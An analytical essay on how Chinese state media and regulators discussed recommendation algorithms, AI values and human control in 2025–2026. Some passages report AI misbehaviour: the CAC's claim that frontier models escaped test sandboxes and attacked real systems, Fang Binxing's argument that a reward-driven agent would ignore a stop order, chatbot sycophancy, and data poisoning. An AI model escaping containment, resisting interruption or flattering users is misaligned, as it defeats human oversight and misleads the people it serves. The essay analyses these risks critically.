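Yang Yuanxi of Kuaishou wanted large AI models to monitor recommendations for bias and cut off low-quality content with an "intelligent circuit breaker". Qian Lei of Alibaba combined technical safety and ideological security in a single principle, arguing that AI should stay under human control throughout and that its output should conform to values and carry positive energy.

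Some of the promises had little to do with ideology. Meituan, a food delivery company, planned to show riders a fatigue warning after eight hours of deliveries in a day and to log them off after twelve.

At the end, representatives of the main internet companies signed a Nanning declaration on "algorithms for good". Guangming Online quotes slogans from it, such as the claim that an algorithm's warmth depends on its developers' attitude, but no targets, deadlines or penalties.

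### Do recommenders narrow what people see?

Xiong, writing about the 2022 rules, traced the idea of the information cocoon to a 2006 book by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Chinese writers usually use the term to mean that a feed shows less variety over time and that the user's opinions narrow as a result. A feed could lose variety without narrowing the user's opinions, since someone whose app shows only cooking clips may still hear plenty of political argument at work.

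Wang Jin asserts both, and adds that cocoons make groups think alike and turn against one another. Wang Jin cites in a footnote a 2019 article from *Guangming Daily*, Wang Jin's own newspaper, but adds no data. Liu, commenting on the youth survey, describes young people who reset their accounts, browse anonymously or organise to "tame" the algorithm. These users do not sound trapped, though Liu doesn't estimate how many there are.

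In Nanning, Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, responded to the theory of information cocoons. He said the company had found that users quickly tire of a feed with only one kind of content, so uniform recommendations are bad for business. Douyin therefore made breaking up cocoons an important goal. Its system now balances more than 100 objectives instead of one and responds faster to what users search for.

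Han had an obvious interest in saying this to the regulator, and the report contains no data to support it. The argument is still plausible. A recommender that maximizes the next click may well serve a tenth cooking clip, but a company that wants to keep the user for another year has reason to offer something else. Jiang's claim that commercial platforms push users into ever narrower feeds would then hold only for companies that optimize just for the next click.

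But users get bored only with sameness they notice. They may tire of cooking clips and welcome football, pets and travel without ever missing a report on a Party congress or an opinion they disagree with. Douyin could relieve their boredom without solving the Party's problem. The tools that Tencent promoted in Nanning, such as a "not interested" button and a choice of categories, could even make that problem worse, because people can use them to filter out official news.

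A proper test would follow the same people for several months with personalized recommendations switched on and off, count the subjects and viewpoints they saw, and measure their opinions separately. Wang Jin, Liu and the executives quoted from Nanning cite no such comparison. Their evidence supports the claim that many young users find their feeds repetitive, but doesn't show that recommenders have weakened anyone's attachment to official values.

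Giving official posts extra weight also may not remedy cocoons. Liu proposes a "diversity weight" that would raise posts that differ from what the user usually sees, whereas Weibo's weight depends on the publisher's label and can raise the same posts for everyone. A football fan might see more variety under Weibo's system, but their feed would become more like an opera fan's. This suits the Party's goal of shared beliefs but offers little to users who want to encounter unfamiliar arguments.

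In May 2025, less than two months after Nanning, the CAC conceded that its campaign had achieved only "some results", according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* reports that Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili had adjusted their features. But the regulator complained that some features worked poorly and the quality of recommended content was still low, and it promised closer oversight.

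## 2026: values, human control and consumer protection

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech to foreign governments, and *Guangming Daily* and its website drew on it for months. In the second of his four proposals, Xi asked governments to make AI a "trusted tool" and keep it "always under human control", using laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi, 2026). Near the end of the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he added that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control.

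In his third proposal, on culture, Xi said that AI should not erode the uniqueness of national cultures and that "humanity's common values" should shape AI's values. *善用人工智能技术促进文明交流互鉴* (Chang Jiang, 2026), a *People's Daily* article that Guangming Online reposted, lists these common values as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. In 2019 Xi had told the Politburo to steer algorithms with mainstream values, but in Shanghai he mentioned neither mainstream values nor ideological security. Democracy and freedom are also core socialist values, so a foreign listener and a Party editor could both approve of Xi's appeal to common values but understand those two words differently.

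"Human control" is also a loose phrase. Xinhua's commentary on the second proposal, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (2026), lists algorithmic bias, information cocoons and data abuse as dangers. All of these can arise while a system is under human control. A recommender that keeps serving cooking clips, for example, is doing what its owner built it to do.

### The regulator's five risks

Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, set out five kinds of AI risk at a press conference on 1 September. Guangming Online reposted the report from the state broadcaster CCTV News, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

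Wang Lihong described five risks. The first was technical weakness, because deep learning systems reason opaquely and a tiny change to the input can produce a wrong answer. The second was extreme loss of control. Frontier models had become much better at finding software flaws, and in recent safety tests some had escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them, and attacked real systems. The third was agents with full access to a user's computer, such as OpenClaw, which an attacker could use to spy on the user. The fourth was misuse, including harmful information and dangerous genetic research, together with the loss of jobs. Last, Wang accused "certain countries" of technological hegemony, saying that they restrict exports, publish false test reports about other countries' models, and use their advantage in training data for "value infiltration" (价值观渗透).

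Loss of control is thus one of the five headings, while value infiltration is a single clause in a complaint about foreign trade policy. The two problems also need different remedies. Developers can test whether a model breaks out of a sandbox, but the test does not measure how the model describes the Korean War. Adding more Chinese books to the training data might change that description, but it would not make the sandbox more secure.

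Wang Lihong gave no evidence that anyone infiltrates values on purpose. Zhang Yichun (2026), *人工智能时代的中华文化主体性*, offers an explanation that requires no government plan. The site reposted the article in July from *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. Zhang Yichun, who works at a state institute for art and technology, points out that the leading models learn mostly from English web pages and pick up Western assumptions from them.

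Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险* (2026) reports a talk given on 20 November by Fang Binxing, an engineer best known abroad as the "father of the Great Firewall", China's system of internet filtering. The article is the site's most detailed account of loss of control over AI, and it contains no ideology. Fang sees no evidence that AI is conscious but thinks it can still be dangerous. He argues that an agent that plans for itself will treat human intervention as an obstacle if its goal carries more weight than its constraints.

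Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 3 for ignoring an order to stop. It nets 7 points by ignoring the order and finishing, and gets nothing by obeying, so training favours disobedience. Fang proposes four limits to prevent this. An agent may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goal, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not in a loop of self-expansion, and call on tools but not widen its own permissions.

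### Jiang Yong on tools and final decisions

*人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* ("The ethical meaning of AI governance") (Jiang Yong, 2026) puts Xi's second proposal in philosophical terms. *Guangming Daily* printed it as a signed theory article on page 6 on 11 September. Jiang Yong is a lecturer, a fairly junior post, in the school of Marxism at Nanjing Normal University.

Jiang Yong's argument starts from Marx, who described machines as organs of the human brain, made by human hands. Marx also held that people apply an "inherent measure" to what they produce. Jiang takes this measure to be moral judgement, which he says AI lacks however well it imitates thinking. He concludes that AI is a tool with no purposes of its own. When an algorithm helps to decide a trial, a diagnosis or the allocation of resources, he argues, it may only advise, and a human must have the final say.

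This is a sensible rule about responsibility because it prevents a court from blaming the software for a wrongful conviction. It is weaker as an account of safety, since Fang's agent also has no purposes of its own and still resists interruption. The human's final say can also become a formality. A judge with two minutes for each of 200 recommendations will probably approve nearly all of them. Jiang Yong wants risk assessment beforehand, monitoring during use and accountability afterwards, which would help, but doesn't say how much time or information the human needs to overrule the machine.

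On values, Jiang Yong follows Xi's third proposal and warns against "value hegemony" in the name of technical standards, arguing that developers should look for a minimum of shared values and respect the ethical traditions of different civilisations. This objection would be fair if a foreign standard counted every answer that favours social harmony over individual choice as a defect. However, Jiang Yong applies it only between civilisations. Chinese law requires domestic chatbots to uphold core socialist values, and the article does not discuss what happens to a Chinese user whose own values differ.

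Jiang Yong also wants institutions that encourage plural thinking and independent judgement, so that people don't become less intelligent as machines advance. Unlike the Marxism Studies articles on recommendation algorithms, Jiang's article never uses the word "ideology".

### What "value alignment" means here

Value alignment means making an AI system's outputs and actions agree with chosen human values. Lu Di (2026), a media researcher at the Communication University of China, defines it as agreement with the ethical values of human society. In the video talk *向善而行：守牢科技发展安全线*, which Guangming Online produced and published on 21 September, Lu calls alignment a technical problem and, even more, a problem of global governance, which countries can solve only by consulting one another across civilisations.

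Later in the talk, Lu Di turns to a different set of values, praising companies in Anhui province for building "mainstream values" into every stage of product development. These values come from the Party, not from consultation between civilisations. The credits thank the cyberspace offices of Anhui and two of its cities, which are local arms of the regulator. This may explain why the talk contains no criticism of the province.

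*人工智能当有四重“文心”* (2026) explains the technical side more clearly, comparing the steps of training a model to a Chinese education. The site labels the essay as its own, but the source link leads to another publication. The essay compares pretraining on huge amounts of text to a child reciting the classics, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers, to a teacher's lessons. It compares reinforcement learning from human feedback to an elder's patient example. In this step, people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

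This procedure doesn't determine whose values the model learns. The same method can teach a model to refuse to help poisoners or to avoid questioning the Party's account of its own history, depending on which answers the raters mark down. Engineers can measure how closely a model follows its raters' judgments, but someone else has to choose the raters and write their instructions.

"Alignment" is also used in a sense unrelated to national values. Li Xiurong (2026), in *当心被AI的“甜言蜜语”牵着走* ("Don't let AI's sweet talk lead you along"), a *Workers' Daily* commentary on the site, discusses "sycophantic alignment" (谄媚性对齐), in which a chatbot is aligned with what its users enjoy hearing, which may not be true or good for them. Developers want people to like their chatbots, and flattery is the easiest way to do that, so the chatbot calls a plainly faulty argument inspiring. Li advises users to ask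 it for criticism.

### Yang Guofu and the student profile

Yang Guofu's (2026) *算法有“度”，育人有“温”* ("Algorithms with measure, education with warmth") applies these ideas to the political education that Chinese universities give all their students. Yang is deputy Party secretary of NingboTech University. *Guangming Daily* printed the article on page 15 on 25 August.

Yang names three dangers. Recommendation algorithms deepen information cocoons and narrow some students' outlook, which Yang calls a risk to values. Teachers and students who rely too heavily on smart tools talk to each other less and lose sight of their own roles. Universities that manage education by data and targets neglect the slow work of forming convictions and moral feeling.

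Yang nevertheless wants universities to collect more data. They would combine records from teaching, student affairs and research into a "digital portrait" of each student, and use it to detect "fluctuations in thinking" (思想波动), predict what the student needs and intervene early. Yang doesn't define a fluctuation. It might mean a student's despair after failing an exam or growing doubts about the Party, and a counsellor should treat those very differently.

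As safeguards, the article recommends that teachers' professional judgement outweigh the data, under the principle "AI assists, humans lead". It also calls on universities to train staff to use AI, control its ethical risks, and assess teachers by their effect on students, including personal guidance, instead of by hours taught. Universities should also grade data by sensitivity and prevent the misuse of data about students' thinking.

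The first of these would do some good. At a university with 20,000 students, of whom 200 need help, software that finds 90% of those 200 but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 180 students correctly and 990 by mistake. A teacher who talks to each flagged student before doing anything else could catch most of the errors.

Grading the data protects against misuse much less than it sounds. It may keep the data from thieves and curious colleagues, but the intended use is itself the problem, since staff would be watching students' opinions in order to change them. Yang gives students no right to see, correct or refuse the profile, while the 2022 provisions at least let app users delete their tags. Students who know about the profile will also be careful about what they write, so their teachers may understand them less well. That would worsen the loss of real contact that Yang fears.

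To counter the cocoons, Yang proposes "reverse recommendation" (反向推荐), in which the software introduces views that differ from those a student usually meets, to train the student's judgement. This is more open than Jiang Junming's plan to push official content at people whose thinking seems fixed. But Yang also wants the design to emphasise "value guidance", so teachers would probably choose the unfamiliar views with an approved conclusion in mind. Reverse recommendation would presumably work only inside the university's own systems and leave students' Douyin feeds unchanged.

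The two proposals also conflict. Some students who read unfamiliar arguments will change their minds. The digital portrait would then register a fluctuation, and staff would step in to correct a change that the university's own recommendation had caused.

### Ideology as "pollution"

On 15 October *Guangming Daily* addressed ideology directly in a forum on "AI pollution", *“人工智能污染”来袭，如何应对* (2026), in which two of its reporters questioned three business and economics scholars. The newspaper commissioned the discussion and chose its subject, so the forum is better evidence of the editors' interests than an essay by an outside academic.

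Meng Lu of Wuhan University divided AI pollution into five types: false information, floods of low-quality text, copyright infringement, fraud and "ideological deviation". Meng Lu used the last term for wrong, one-sided or distorted accounts that models give of modern history, national development and culture. Meng Lu attributed this mainly to foreign models, but added that some Chinese models may also produce statements that contradict mainstream values or historical fact because of biased training data. In Meng Lu's view, such output erodes mainstream ideology and quietly misleads the young.

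Meng Lu gave an example for each of the first four types, such as a cloned voice that persuades someone to transfer money to a supposed relative, but gave no example of ideological deviation and no count of how often it happens. The category also combines factual errors with political disagreements, and calling both "pollution" makes the disagreements look like flaws in the data. Anyone can check whether a model has invented a battle, but whether its account of a real battle is "one-sided" depends on whose account is the standard.

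Another participant, Li Shaobo of the Southern University of Science and Technology, quoted research in which training data containing only 0.01% false text led to 11.2% more harmful output. This supports the worry that someone could poison a model with very little false text, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned one with foreign values. Li Shaobo expects future polluters to aim at particular groups and events with "targeted cognitive manipulation".

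Qin Lu (2026), in *提高舆论引导和舆情处置能力*, makes stronger claims about AI than anyone at the forum. Qin Lu, a deputy department head at the Central Party School, published the article in *Study Times*, and Guangming Online reposted it in September. Qin Lu describes AI as increasingly the main battlefield of the world's ideological contest, and argues that models have an inherent ideological security risk because developers can inject a value position at every stage of training. Qin Lu is more careful about the public, warning officials not to treat online anger merely as a fire to put out and arguing that trending topics often have little to do with what most people think.

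The site also published an article about something close to cognitive warfare, though it doesn't use the term. Guo Bingxin (2026), in *人工智能缘何成为战争宣传“双刃剑”？*, starts with AI-made videos of kittens firing assault rifles and ends with data poisoning. Guo suggests that an enemy could slip mislabelled examples into a propaganda system's data so that it classified war-weariness as high morale. The system would then choose the wrong messages and help the enemy. Guo cites no case of this happening.

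The AI fakes that police deal with are usually more mundane. On 24 November the site reposted *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026), a set of ten cases of AI-made rumours from the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau. They include a fake video of a glass bridge collapsing at Zhangjiajie and an invented exam scandal. In nine cases the motive was attention, followers or sales, and in the tenth it was a pop fan's resentment. Three people faced criminal measures and the others administrative penalties. None of the cases concerns Party history or foreign values, though the police chose them for publicity and they may not be typical.

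The CAC's own campaign against AI misuse was far larger. By September it had removed more than 5.61 million items and penalised over 49,000 accounts, according to *有图有真相？AI时代，眼见未必为实* (2026), a *China Youth Daily* commentary on the site. The commentary doesn't give separate figures for scams and political items.

### Goals, riders and hotel rooms

Guangming Online's September video for cybersecurity week is one of two texts from the same autumn about commercial goals. It explains that every recommender pursues a goal its designers chose, so the effect on users depends on who controls it. According to the video, users get valuable information if that person protects the public interest, but the software harvests their attention if that person cares only about clicks and profit. The video doesn't mention the state, although the 2022 provisions already give the regulator some control over recommenders.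 It recommends caution and media literacy but doesn't tell viewers that they have a legal right to turn off personalized recommendations.

Zhang Shaolan mentions the off switch in the *Guangming Daily* column of 28 October. Zhang bases the argument on Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a measure starts to distort behaviour when it becomes a target. A food delivery platform measures punctuality because good service is hard to measure. It sets time limits from average data and fines or downgrades riders who miss them. But rain, traffic, slow kitchens and locked buildings cause delays that riders can't control. To avoid the penalties, riders speed and change lanes, which makes the platform more efficient but puts them in danger.

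If trips take 30 minutes on average and vary evenly on both sides, a limit set at that average makes about half of them late even when every rider does the job properly. If riders then speed and bring the average down to 27 minutes, a platform that recalculates its limit from the new data will lower it to 27. Zhang doesn't describe this reduction, but it follows from the system in the column.

Zhang applies the same reasoning to prices. A court in Shaoxing heard the case of a long-standing member of a booking platform who had paid more for a hotel room than the hotel's listed price. A platform that pursues sales and knows what each customer will pay can quietly charge loyal customers more. Zhang cites Article 24 of the personal information protection law, which bans using automated decisions to set unreasonably different prices. Zhang also cites the 2022 provisions for transparency and choice,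 but not their articles on pricing or on workers' pay and rest, which would have supported the argument. The column relies instead on official guidance about new forms of employment when it discusses riders.

Ideology is not part of Zhang's argument. He uses official phrases such as "Chinese-style modernisation" and lists content quality among the things neglected in pursuit of a narrow target, but never mentions mainstream values, public opinion or national security. The column makes the 2022 provisions look like a consumer protection law.

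Goodhart's law also applies to official content, though Zhang doesn't extend it to that case. In Nanning, Weibo's chief executive cited the media's share of trending current-affairs topics. If regulators treat that share as a measure of success, Weibo has a reason to raise it even when nobody reads the posts.
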